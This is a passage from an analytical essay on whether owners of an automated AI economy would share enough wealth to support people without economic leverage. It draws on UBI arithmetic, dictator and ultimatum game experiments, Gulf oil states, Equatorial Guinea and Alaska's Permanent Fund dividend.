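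This result cannot be right, because the formula reaches 11% of GDP only if machines earn 190% of GDP. A state that takes 14.5% of the machines' income and loses 60% of that to running costs keeps 5.8%. Even if machines earned every dollar in the economy, the state would keep 5.8% of GDP, about half of what the UBI costs.

The idea works if taxes are higher. If the state takes a third of the machines' income and running costs are 50%, Nayebi finds a threshold of about three. The state would then keep a sixth of what the machines earn, so they would have to earn 66% of GDP, which is high but possible. With running costs between 50% and 60%, the state has to take at least 22% to 28% of the machines' income, however good the AI is. A modest UBI in a rich country therefore needs a government able to raise taxes on the owners of AI well above today's level, but it doesn't need a hundredfold expansion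 of the economy.

Nayebi also finds that the UBI becomes affordable sooner under a monopoly than under competition, because there is more profit to share out. That holds if the state can take the profit, but a single company that owned most of the world's AI would be the hardest to tax.

### Whether comfort has a fixed price

Machines can make food, clothes and furniture cheaper almost without limit, but they can't make more land on Earth. In his Astral Codex Ten reply to Laine, Alexander predicted that anything in fixed supply, including land, would "balloon in value" as humanity grew and spread through space. He meant this as advice for investors, but it is also a reason to doubt that a small share of AI wealth would be enough for people who rent, since their rents could rise with land values.

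Suppose that $5,000 of the $20,000 goes on land and energy, and that owners who want the same land and energy for their machines bid up the price in step with world income. After a hundredfold expansion, a person's land and energy would cost $500,000 a year, and everything else would still cost $15,000. The share needed would be 35% instead of 1.4%, and further growth could not bring it below 34%.

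That is close to the worst case. Data centres can go in deserts and perhaps in orbit, people can live in towers, and the extra energy that AI helps to produce may keep energy prices down. Laine's calculation partly allows for the problem. It measures wealth by how much of what people need it can buy, so if rents soar, the 16 doublings take longer. Owners could also let people use some land for free, but they would give up whatever their machines could have earned there, and that amount would grow as the machines improved.

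Length of life raises a stranger problem, which came up in a dispute over the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of it, describes the economics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). As AI takes over most office jobs, American voters create a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The scenario assumes America makes only good choices, so it isn't evidence of whether owners or voters would be willing to share, but it illustrates how cheap sharing might become.

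In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space and may sell them for assets on Earth. The wealthy buy up other people's galaxies, and most of humanity ends up as a permanent underclass, though a rich one by today's standards. Alexander says the team kept this out of the main text because it worried that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. The writers meant the epilogue as a sketch and expect that very capable AIs would work out most of the details.

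Critics object to accepting such an underclass because usable energy is finite and, in the very long run, limits how long a person can live. Somebody with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as somebody with one, so the poor would have shorter lives as well as fewer possessions. Defenders reply that a person offered a thousand times their present wealth and an end to ageing should accept gladly, however much others own.

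If the critics are right, a comfortable life has no fixed cost, because people can always spend more on living longer. On the narrower question of whether people will have food, a home and a doctor, the defenders are more convincing, since the person with one galaxy will not notice the difference for billions of years. The critics' point is stronger for medicine. Rich countries are far wealthier than they were a few centuries ago, but poor people there still die because they cannot afford treatments that their richer neighbours can. If new treatments raised the cost of a decent life to $200,000 a year, the share needed in an economy 100 times today's size would go back up to 13.7%.

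The critics also want to ban people from selling their claims. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry. Davidson's plan for giving everyone capital would prevent such sales by letting people draw only the returns.

Even if people are not allowed to sell their claims, someone still has to enforce those claims. That is difficult enough on Earth, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor seized an inhabited galaxy, the news might not reach neighbouring galaxies for millions of years.

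### When the money arrives

People need the money when their wages stop, and the economy may not have grown much by then. If AI had replaced most workers but only doubled world output, giving everyone $20,000 a year would take 68% of all income. Scott Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that workers in the first industries affected "may have a very bad time" before the growth comes. He calls their suffering temporary, but accepts that it might affect a very large group of people and last longer than their savings.

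Alexander's example of an investor with $25,000 shows how quickly savings could run out. Suppose the stock market doubles every year, so that $25,000 left alone would grow a hundredfold in about seven years. An investor who has lost their job and needs $20,000 a year to live on withdraws that amount at the start of the first year. The remaining $5,000 doubles to $10,000, which covers only the first half of the second year. People who keep their jobs a few years longer, or who start with $200,000, become rich.

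A government could cover the gap by borrowing against future growth or by taxing the owners early. The gap isn't very large in the United States, where a fifth of today's national income would be enough. It is much larger in countries that lose their export and office jobs to AI and have few AI companies to tax. Laine noted that states would find it hard to extend a UBI to foreigners under politics like today's, and that only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies.

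### Whether the owners would give it

If the economy grows enough, land stays affordable, and somebody pays for the early years, it is fairly certain that society could provide for everyone, but much less certain that it would be willing to.

Alexander's comparison with present-day giving is weaker than it looks. The 25% that Americans redistribute through government comes from taxes, and the recipients can vote. Only the 2% they give to charity is voluntary, and much of that goes to churches, universities and hospitals rather than to people who need an income.

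The share needed to end extreme poverty is already tiny. About 800 million people live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Paying each of them the full $3 would cost less than $900 billion a year, or about 0.7% of world output, and lifting them to the line would cost less because they already have some income. The world has not done this, partly because war and bad government can keep money from reaching the people it is meant for. But rich people and rich countries could easily give far more than they do, and a hundredfold fall in the cost would lead them to give enough only if cost is what is stopping them.

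Critics of Alexander's argument point out that if powerful people have some small wish to be kind, they may also have some wish to dominate. Vast differences in power would make it easier to act on both wishes. Some powerless people would live under a generous owner and others under a cruel one, and the average generosity of owners would do little to help the second group.

One answer is that modern states keep welfare recipients and prisoners alive, although those in power presumably don't need either group. This is evidence against the bleakest view, that the powerful stop supporting people as soon as they have no use for them. But both groups have some leverage, since welfare recipients and their relatives can vote and prisoners can go to court. Prison also illustrates the critics' worry, because it keeps people fed and housed while controlling nearly everything they do.

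An owner who wants subjects still needs people. In one of the futures that Astral Codex Ten imagines, each plutocrat rules a colony world as an immortal god-king, and they compete for inhabitants by offering better material conditions. The inhabitants have some leverage, but only if the ruler can't stop them from leaving.

Even a generous owner may not be generous to everyone. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that once people can no longer withhold their labour, nothing prevents those in power from halving the UBI of anyone with the wrong politics. By the share formula, cutting off a tenth of humanity entirely would save the owners 0.14% of their income in an economy 100 times as large as today's. They would have almost no financial reason to do it, but money would also matter little in deciding whether to restore support, so that decision would depend on what the owners thought of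 the people they had cut off.

Finally, generous owners may hold a smaller share of wealth over time. Suppose two owners begin with equal fortunes and earn the same return, but one gives away 1% of their wealth each year. After a century, the giver has 0.99^100, or about 37%, of what the other has. If such givers started with half of all wealth, they would hold 27% after a century and less than 5% after three.

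The recipients might not notice at first that the giver is falling behind. If both fortunes earn 5% a year, the giver's still grows 48-fold over the century, so 1% of it buys 48 times as much. The recipients would be in trouble if the non-givers used their larger fortunes to outbid everyone for land or to take control of the government. Other spending also slows a fortune's growth as much as giving does, so an owner who gives away 1% a year keeps up with one who spends that 1% on yachts, and both fall behind one who reinvests everything.

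A tax would solve this problem if someone could collect it from owners who did not want to pay. If every owner paid the same 1%, the generous ones would not fall behind the others, and the payments could continue for as long as the tax did.

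## Experiments on giving to people who cannot retaliate

In an economy a hundred times as large as today's, owners could keep everyone comfortable by giving away a little over 1% of their income. Economists and psychologists have measured for decades how much people share with strangers who can do nothing for them in return. Most of their experiments are variations on two simple games.

### Two games and a veto

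In the ultimatum game, two strangers have $10 to divide. One, the allocator, proposes a split, such as $7 for the allocator and $3 for the other person, the recipient. If the recipient accepts, each gets the proposed amount. If the recipient refuses, both get nothing.

In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse. The allocator decides how much to hand over, and the game ends there.

Someone who cared only about money would keep the whole $10 in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, the same person would offer a cent, expecting the recipient to prefer a cent to nothing. But real recipients often refuse low offers, and allocators know it. The power to refuse is a form of leverage, so the difference between what allocators give in the two games roughly measures how much leverage adds. The amount they give in the dictator game is closer to a measure of goodwill.

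In *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) asked allocators to divide $10 with a recipient. Allocators offered nearly half on average when the recipient could refuse the offer, and roughly a quarter when the recipient could not.

Later researchers pooled the results of many such experiments. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, found that dictators gave away 28.3% on average. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) put the average ultimatum offer at 40%. On $10, that is $2.83 without a veto and $4 with one. But recipients rejected 16% of ultimatum offers, mostly low ones, and got nothing when they did, so the average recipient ended up with between $3.36 and $4. The veto was therefore worth between about 50 cents and $1.17.

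If the owners of AI gave away the same share as the average dictator in these experiments, they would give about twenty times what a comfortable life for everyone would cost in that much larger economy. But few dictators gave close to the average. About 36% gave nothing, so the rest must have given about $4.40 on average. This variation matters more to a population that depends on a single owner or government than to one supported by thousands of owners, whose gifts would average out.

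Players in dictator games also give more to people who need it. When Eckel and Grossman (1996) replaced the anonymous student recipient with the American Red Cross, the average gift rose from about 10% to about 30%. This is more encouraging for people who might otherwise starve than for people who are just much poorer than they used to be.

### Whether a little power is worse than none

Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, introduced a way to vary the recipient's power between a full veto and none. A refusal multiplies both players' proposed amounts by a number called delta. Suppose the allocator proposes to keep $7 and give $3. If delta is 0, refusing leaves both with nothing, as in the ultimatum game. If delta is 0.9, refusing leaves them with $6.30 and $2.70, so the recipient can do only slight damage. If delta is 1, refusing changes nothing and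 the game becomes a dictator game. Suleiman found that offers tend to fall as delta rises.

Some people lower their offers more than others when the recipient cannot retaliate. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, first gave students at Leiden University nine choices about sharing points with a stranger. They used the answers to separate "prosocials", who favoured equal shares, from "proselfs", who wanted the most for themselves or wanted to beat the other person. The students then divided 100 chips.

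| Chips offered out of 100 | Refusal destroys everything | Refusal destroys 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocials | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Proselfs | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| All allocators | 47.3 | 38.7 |

The small drop among prosocials could be due to chance. The proselfs cut their offers by nearly a third, although they expected the recipients to be unhappy about it. In a companion experiment, where each chip was worth twice as much to the allocator as to the recipient, proselfs also offered less if the recipient didn't know about the difference in value.

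When recipients had a full veto, the two groups behaved almost identically. The promises of today's AI owners are hard to judge for the same reason.

In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) found that allocators lowered their offers as power shifted in their favour, but raised them again when the recipient became completely powerless. The researchers' explanation is that allocators see a recipient with a weak veto as an opponent and work out how little that person will accept, but feel responsible for a recipient who has no veto and is therefore helpless. Recipients, however, preferred more power to less and expected to do worse without it.

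If whole societies worked like this, people might fare worst while they were losing their leverage, when their strikes were too weak to win much but still made those in power see them as opponents. They might fare somewhat better once they had no leverage left.

The explanation has some support. Van Dijk and Vermunt had already found in 2000 that dictators felt more strongly than ultimatum allocators that they ought to share fairly, according to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*. The evidence for the effect itself is weaker. The nearest thing to a replication is an experiment by van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2016), in *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*. They told 156 students that another player had trusted them to divide 60 chips. The students gave that player 27.8 chips if a refusal would destroy everything, 25.4 if it would destroy half and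 27.7 if it would do nothing. The players with partial power got the least, as Handgraaf and colleagues would predict, but differences this small could easily be chance. The students were also repaying someone's trust, which few AI owners would feel they were doing.

Van Dijk and colleagues confirmed that powerless people are too pessimistic. Students in the recipient role expected about 24 of the 60 chips if they had a full veto but only 16 if they had none.

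Comparing separate experiments suggests the opposite of what Handgraaf and colleagues found. The Leiden students facing a 10% veto offered 38.7% of their chips, well above the 28.3% that dictators give on average. The two groups of players differ, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it would be unwise to count on the effect. Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) also found, in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, that shifting the balance of power changed what people offered but not how much they donated. This suggests that when power shifts, only the strategic part of an offer changes and goodwill stays about the same.

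A sense of responsibility may also fade in people who are used to power, whereas allocators in a laboratory have had power for only a few minutes. *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008) reports a study in which participants told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion in response to the other person's story.

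### When the allocator can also take

An allocator in the standard dictator game can give or do nothing, while a real power holder can usually also take. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave each player $5 and the allocator a further $5. Allocators could give just as easily in every version of the game, but fewer did when they could also take. When they could only give, 71% gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. Among other allocators, who could either give or take up to $1 of the recipient's money, 35% gave something, and the average gift fell to 33 cents. When allocators could take all $5, 10% gave, and the average allocator took about $2.50.

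Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator Game Giving*, also found that people gave less once they could take, and suspected that much of the usual giving is an artefact of the experiment. Participants who can only give may conclude that the experimenter wants them to. People may also judge a choice by its alternatives. Giving nothing is the meanest option in the standard game, but it looks quite decent to somebody who could have taken $5. Owners of an automated economy might likewise feel generous just for leaving other people's land alone.

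Engel found that an option to take had no significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that the effect is sizeable, although most of Engel's other results held up.

In List's final version, both players first worked for their money. Allocators could again take up to $5, but most neither gave nor took. Allocators' respect for earned property protected recipients better than their generosity had when the money was unearned.

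People give more to recipients who seem to own the property already, even if the recipients didn't earn it. In *Ethics in economic decision-making*, Leliveld (2009) had students divide 100 chips, each worth twice as much to the allocator as to the recipient. Some saw a picture with the chips on the allocator's side of a table, and others saw them on the recipient's side. The possible splits were the same, but recipients got an average of 49 chips when the chips were pictured on the allocator's side and 64 when they were on the recipient's. This is a further reason to prefer an endowment of capital to an annual handout. However, Leliveld's recipients could veto any split, so some allocators may have feared that a recipient who felt robbed would refuse.

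The power to retaliate does not always stop people from taking. Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2026), in *Deterring Exploitation*, ran a game in which one player can take the other's money. Victims could punish the taker by destroying the taker's money, in some versions at no cost to themselves. They punished much more when it was free, but the takers took just as much. Letting takers give money instead also made no difference on its own. When the researchers combined the two changes, the average share taken fell from 60% to below 40%. Fear of punishment seems to have reduced taking only when the takers could also give.

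### Distance, earned money and repetition

In dictator games, the person dividing the money usually knows that the experimenter will see their choice. In the 1994 study *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues hid each decision from everyone else, including the experimenter. Around six in ten dictators kept everything, and choices were more selfish than in any earlier experiment. The researchers concluded that people share mainly because of what they expect others to do or think, and much less because they privately want equality.

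Some people give money to strangers they will never meet. Johannesson and Persson (2000) ran a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much of a sum to give to a recipient who has no say. They picked recipients at random from the Swedish adult population and posted them the money. About a third of dictators gave something, the same proportion as when the recipients were fellow students, though the average gift was slightly smaller.

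People give more to recipients they can see. Bohnet and Frey found that the average gift rose from about a quarter of the money to about half when the two players could identify each other. The owners of an automated economy would never meet most of the people who depended on them, although journalists and charities can make a few of those people visible.

Dictators give much less when they have earned the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) found that about one in five dictators kept all of a $10 stake that the experimenters had given them. When dictators earned the $10 by answering test questions, about four in five kept it all. Almost all did so when they had earned the money and the experimenters could not see their choices.

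Good luck has the opposite effect. Dictators who doubled their money in a game of chance gave away about 37%, compared with about 27% among those whose money stayed the same, according to *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. If machines did all the work, owners might come to see their wealth as luck, especially if they had inherited it, though the founders of AI companies are more likely to feel they earned theirs.

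It is less clear whether people become stingier when they have earned the allocator's *position* as well as the money. Hoffman and colleagues reported that they do in the ultimatum game, but *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people that failed to reproduce this. How people gained the position may also matter. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* reports that allocators who had cheated to gain power gave less to powerless recipients but more to recipients with a veto. The people who would do most to gain control of AI may therefore be the least generous with it, but behave well while others can still stop them.

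Most of these experiments measure one decision, whereas people without leverage would need somebody to go on giving for decades. In *Selfish in the End?*, Brosig, Riechmann and Weimann (2007) had the same people play dictator games and similar games on several occasions. Concern for others explained many of the choices at first, but by the last round selfishness explained behaviour best. Only the selfish people behaved consistently. People might get bored of being kind in a game and remain kind outside it, but this is still among the more worrying results for anyone who would have to rely on goodwill.

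### From a few dollars to a livelihood

Larger sums make little difference to ultimatum offers, at least up to a point. Researchers saw no clear change when the stake rose from $10 to $100. Offers in Indonesia also did not change when Cameron raised the stake from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah, about three times what an average person spent in a month.

Recipients do behave differently when the sums are very large. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) offered poor villagers in India a share of up to 1,600 hours' worth of wages. At that level recipients almost never refused, even though allocators offered them a smaller percentage. The power to refuse is of little use to someone who needs the money to live, so people who depended on an AI owner for food would have little leverage from threatening to refuse it.

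Most dictator games involve tens of dollars, so the record of the Giving Pledge is a better guide to how people treat a fortune.

The players are also equals, mostly students in the same room who could just as easily have drawn the other role. An allocator can think "that might have been me", but owners of an automated economy would have no such reminder. Unlike companies and states, laboratory allocators do not compete with one another.

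The recipient in an experiment takes the $3 and goes home, and the allocator gains nothing from keeping the recipient poor. A ruler, by contrast, may worry that people who receive land or voting shares will use them to demand more. The experiments are therefore probably a better guide to gifts of food and money than to gifts of capital.

Most of these games have no third-party enforcer, but a few researchers have added one. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, let an observer pay to reduce a dictator's earnings. Almost two-thirds of observers did so when the dictator shared unfairly, though they had nothing to gain. Güth and van Damme (1998) had an allocator divide money among three people, one of whom could veto the split and one of whom had no say. Veto holders rejected the split when their own share was low, but not when the powerless person's share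 was low. Rejecting it would have lost them their own share, whereas the observers in the first experiment had separate money. An advocate paid by the person in power may be similarly reluctant to risk that income for anyone else.

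## Oil income paid to citizens in the Gulf monarchies and Alaska

For decades, the rulers of oil states have decided each year how much of the national income to share with people whose work and taxes produced very little of it. An oilfield employs few people and sells mostly to foreigners, so a government that owns one can pay its bills without much help from its population. Oil states are the closest existing example of governments providing for people who have no economic leverage, which is why Drago and Laine modelled their "intelligence curse" on them.

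### Rentier states and the resource curse

Economists call income rent when it comes from owning something, such as land or a mine, rather than from work or risk. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, defined a rentier state as one that lives mainly on rent from abroad, where only a few people help to generate the rent and the government receives most of it. The Arab oil states fitted this definition closely. Oil supplied more than 90% of their governments' revenue, and at most 3% of their workers produced or distributed it.

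Scholars developed rentier state theory to explain why oil-rich countries were not becoming democracies, according to the review *Rentier State Theory 50 years on*. Beblawi argued that people who pay virtually no tax ask for much less say in politics. Whether oil also makes ordinary people poorer is a separate question, and the evidence on it has shifted.

The best-known case for a "resource curse" is *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995), in which Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries whose raw-material exports were large relative to GDP in the early 1970s grew more slowly over the next two decades. But this ratio can also be high because the rest of a country's economy is weak. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, and one has $90 billion of other output while the other has $10 billion, oil is 10% of GDP in the first and 50% in the second. The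 second looks five times as oil-rich even though it exports the same amount.

Studies that avoid this problem report better outcomes. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Brock Smith, 2015) compared countries before and after they began to exploit a major resource, and found that doing so made developing countries richer. *Oil, Growth, and Health* (Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui, 2013) found little robust evidence that oil slows growth and some evidence that it improves health.

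Oil money can still be lost before it reaches citizens. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013) that Brazilian municipalities with oil reported spending much more on public services, but services and household incomes improved far less than the reported spending implied, if at all.

I would not put much weight on the average effect, because rulers with oil income have treated their people very differently, and someone without leverage has to live under one particular ruler.

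### What Gulf citizens receive

Kuwait was probably the first Gulf state to share its oil income widely. In the early 1950s its ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from prominent families at prices that bore little relation to its market value. According to Beblawi, the ruler wanted to give these families a stake in the new state. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) later did the same. Governments also came to offer schooling, health care and much else free or very cheaply, and to employ most citizens who wanted a job.

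By the early 2010s, the state employed 92% of working Qataris, 90% of Emiratis and around 80% of Saudis and Kuwaitis, according to *Laboring Against Themselves* (Al-Atiqi, 2013). Many of these jobs are a way of handing out income. Beblawi remarks that civil servants usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours.

The New Republic listed some other benefits from the years after 2011. Qatar's government paid for most of its citizens' health care, housing, education and pensions. Kuwait gave newly married couples $7,200 and offered them loans to set up a home. The UAE agreed to pay off debts of up to $1.36 million for citizens who had borrowed too much. Many newlyweds in Bahrain, which has little oil left, had a legal right to a government house, but some had to wait at least 15 years.

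Kuwait's government spent 23.6 billion dinars, or about $77 billion, in its 2025–2026 fiscal year, according to figures in Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026). That is roughly $50,000 for each of about 1.5 million citizens, although foreign residents use some of the services. Judged only on material welfare, this is one of the most generous arrangements in the world.

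### The spending of 2011

In early 2011, popular uprisings overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia came home on 23 February after three months of medical treatment abroad. Within hours he announced about $36 billion of benefits, including a year of unemployment pay and a permanent 15% rise for government workers, as MEED's *Returning king announces massive handouts as protests engulf Arab world* reported. In March he added $93 billion (Knowledge at Wharton gives the sequence). The two packages came to around $6,000 per citizen and included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

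The other Gulf rulers did much the same. Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and free staple foods for more than a year. Officially, the gifts marked the fiftieth anniversary of independence. Qatar raised civilian state salaries by 60% and military officers' pay by 120%.

If governments were this generous because they feared revolt, spending should have grown fastest where people protested most. The New Republic's figures for current spending allow a rough check.

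| Country | Protests, 2011–2012 | Rise in current spending, 2010–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | In many cities | 29.5% |
| Bahrain | Mass uprising | 20.7% |
| Kuwait | Large rallies, the biggest in late 2012 | 15.9% |
| Qatar | No large protests | 15.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | Sporadic, mostly in the east | 14.2% |
| UAE | No large protests | 10.7% |

The order is roughly what we would expect if the rulers spent out of fear, but six countries is a very small sample, and oil at more than $100 a barrel made it easy for most of them to spend more. Qatar fits this explanation less well. Its citizens numbered only about 250,000 and had not protested, yet they got some of the largest pay rises in the region. The emir may have been taking precautions, or he may simply have wanted them to be rich and could afford it.

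Kuwaitis also pressed the state for more money, and thousands of state employees went on strike in 2011. After the government raised oil workers' pay by up to 66% that September, customs officers and Kuwait Airways staff stepped up their demands. By March 2012 the government had agreed to a 25% rise across the public sector. According to Al-Atiqi, the finance minister warned at the time that public wages had reached 85% of oil revenue.

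### What the rulers took back

Oil prices halved in the second half of 2014 and stayed low for years. The Gulf states had been selling fuel, power and water to their residents far below world prices. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSIW) cites IMF estimates that energy subsidies cost these states as much as $106 billion in 2013 and nearly $60 billion in 2015. Some of that fall would have happened without any subsidy cuts, because cheaper oil narrowed the gap between domestic and world prices.

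The UAE and Saudi Arabia raised energy prices in 2015, and Oman, Bahrain and Qatar followed in 2016 and 2017, according to IISD's *Energy Pricing Reforms in the Gulf*. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain then introduced a 5% value-added tax. In *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East*, Krane treats these changes as a challenge to the standard theory, which implied that rulers could not withdraw benefits or impose taxes without offering people a say in return.

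Cutting wages was harder. In September 2016, Saudi Arabia cancelled bonuses and allowances for state employees, the first time it had ever cut civil servants' pay. About two-thirds of working Saudis had public jobs, according to Public Finance Focus' *Saudi Arabia restores civil service perks* (2017). The king restored all the bonuses and allowances in April 2017. The government cited better budget figures, but the decree also followed calls for protests in four cities, Egypt Independent's *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets* reported. Two months later, another decree backdated the restored payments to the day of the cut. It was part of a series of decrees, one of which made the king's son, Mohammed bin Salman, crown prince (MEED). A ruler arranging a disputed succession has an obvious reason to keep soldiers and civil servants content.

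The Saudi government eventually got its savings. In January 2018 it softened the new tax and higher fuel prices with a monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals ($267) for state employees. When oil prices collapsed again in 2020, it scrapped the allowance and tripled the tax to 15%, and this time the king did not back down. After the earlier price rises, the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Striking the Right Balance?* had judged that the bargain between Gulf rulers and citizens was less rigid than people had thought, but that rulers might not be able to change it much more. Saudi Arabia, which has many more citizens to support from each barrel than Qatar or Kuwait, went on to change it considerably more.

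The war with Iran that began in early 2026 is a harder test. The IMF expects the Gulf economies to shrink by 4.8% this year (Nagraj, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*, 2026). Higher oil prices have not prevented this, because exporters cannot profit from oil they are unable to ship (Euronews, *Why higher oil prices are not saving Gulf economies*, 2026). The war is also draining reserves that governments had meant for the years after oil, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026).

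When Qatar had to suspend production of liquefied natural gas, its main export, it responded by cutting foreign aid by about 85% and the budgets of state bodies by up to 30%, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Qatar Implements Sweeping Spending Cuts Amid Regional Conflict* (Lion, 2026). Foreigners, who have no leverage over the emir, lost a much larger share of their funding.

Kuwait has kept its subsidies on basic foods (Arab Times' *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles* (2026)) and turned to its savings for money. Since 1976 it has put part of its oil income into a Future Generations Fund, which the government was not supposed to spend. MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026) reported that in September the emir issued a decree that lets the government draw on the fund within strict caps. The decree benefits today's citizens at the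 expense of people who are too young to object or not yet born.

### Migrants and the Bidoon

Most people who live in Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait are not citizens, and they receive a fraction of what citizens do. Each migrant traditionally depends on a sponsor, the *kafil*, who may be an employer or a citizen who lends his name to a foreigner's business for a cut of the proceeds. Beblawi described citizenship under this system as a financial asset. During a stock-market boom, some Kuwaitis sold the use of their citizenship certificates to people who wanted to buy more than their own ration of new shares.

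In 2011 Saudi Arabia promised its unemployed citizens $553 a month. In 2021 Qatar set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, and required employers to provide food and lodging or pay another $220. An unemployed Saudi could therefore get more than a migrant building a stadium in Qatar might earn a decade later.

This counts against the claim that power holders look after the people whose work they need. Gulf economies would stop within days without migrants, whereas many citizens could stop working with little effect. But the migrants' labour gives them little leverage, because the state can deport anyone who strikes and employers can hire replacements from Nepal or Bangladesh. Much of the limited improvement in their conditions is due to third-party enforcers. Trade unions brought a complaint against Qatar at the International Labour Organization in 2014, when the country badly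 wanted its football World Cup to go well. Before the tournament opened, Qatar loosened sponsors' control over whether migrants could change jobs or leave the country.

Kuwait's Bidoon, whose name comes from the Arabic for "without nationality", can be compared more closely with citizens. There are around 100,000 of them, and many descend from families who lived in Kuwait before independence but did not register when the state drew up its lists of citizens. This mattered little for a generation, as they went to state schools and clinics and filled much of the lower ranks of the army and police.

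In 1986 Kuwait's government began to treat the Bidoon, its stateless residents, as illegal residents and to shut them out of free schooling, health care and most state jobs. After Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, it accused many of them of collaboration and dismissed most of those who had served in the army and police. The Bidoon spoke the same language as Kuwaiti citizens, followed the same religion and had lived under the same ruling family. Making them citizens would have been expensive then, because there were more than 200,000 of them and fewer than a million citizens. Kuwait still has not done so, although it would now increase the number of citizens by less than a tenth.

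The Bidoon, none of whom received the 1,000 dinars, also protested in February 2011. The police broke up the marches with tear gas and water cannon. The government then offered free health care, schooling and ration cards, but families have often struggled to get them.

Citizens can lose their status too. Since 2024 the Kuwaiti government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. It said that many of these women would keep their pensions and other benefits, but both are now at the government's discretion.

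### Equatorial Guinea

A ruler with plenty of oil and few citizens can also give them almost nothing. Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979 in Equatorial Guinea, a small country on the west coast of Africa. Oil companies found large offshore fields in the 1990s, and by around 2010 national income per head was close to $20,000, not far below Portugal's.

A household survey in Equatorial Guinea in 2006, well into the oil boom, classed 77% of the population as poor. *Manna From Heaven?* (2017), a Human Rights Watch report, found that in the years with available figures the government spent only 2% to 3% of its budget on health and a similar share on education. Most of the money went on construction, and some construction contracts went to companies in which officials had a stake. As the country got richer, coverage of the tuberculosis vaccine among infants fell from 99% in 1997 to 64%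 in 2015.

Production has since declined, and income per head is now about $7,000. Roughly 70 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five. In Ghana, where income per head is about a third as high, around 40 do.

Obiang did not need his people's taxes, and because Moroccan soldiers helped to guard him for decades, he did not depend entirely on local soldiers. Kuwait's rulers, by contrast, had relied on merchant families for money before oil, and those families expected to be consulted. This history probably explains more of the difference between the two countries than how kind their rulers were, although we can't clearly separate the two explanations.

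Foreign prosecutors were the only outsiders who recovered anything for the population. US prosecutors made Obiang's son, the vice-president, give up property that they said he had bought with corrupt money. In 2021 the US government announced that $26.6 million of the proceeds, about $16 a person, would pay for vaccines and medicines in Equatorial Guinea.

### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaska's oil income goes to a government that its residents elect. In 1976, with large oil revenues on the way, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the fund and allows the principal to be used only for investments, so legislators cannot spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. By February 2026 the fund was worth $86.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund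 Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

The constitution does not mention a dividend. The legislature created that by ordinary law, and after the US Supreme Court struck down a first version that paid long-term residents more, Alaskans received their first $1,000 each in 1982. The formula is still on the books. It adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, halves that and divides it among everyone eligible:

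*d* = 0.5 × 0.21 × (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *Y*₃ + *Y*₄ + *Y*₅) / *n*,

where *d* is the dividend, each *Y* is one year's income and *n* is the number of recipients. If the fund earned $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500.

For more than thirty years, Alaska paid the dividend set by its formula. Then oil prices fell, leaving the state with a huge budget deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved the usual transfer, an estimated $1.362 billion, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each Alaskan got $1,022 instead of about $2,000. Walker called the veto his hardest decision as governor and said it was necessary for dividends to continue (Associated Press (2017)). The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote but never held one.

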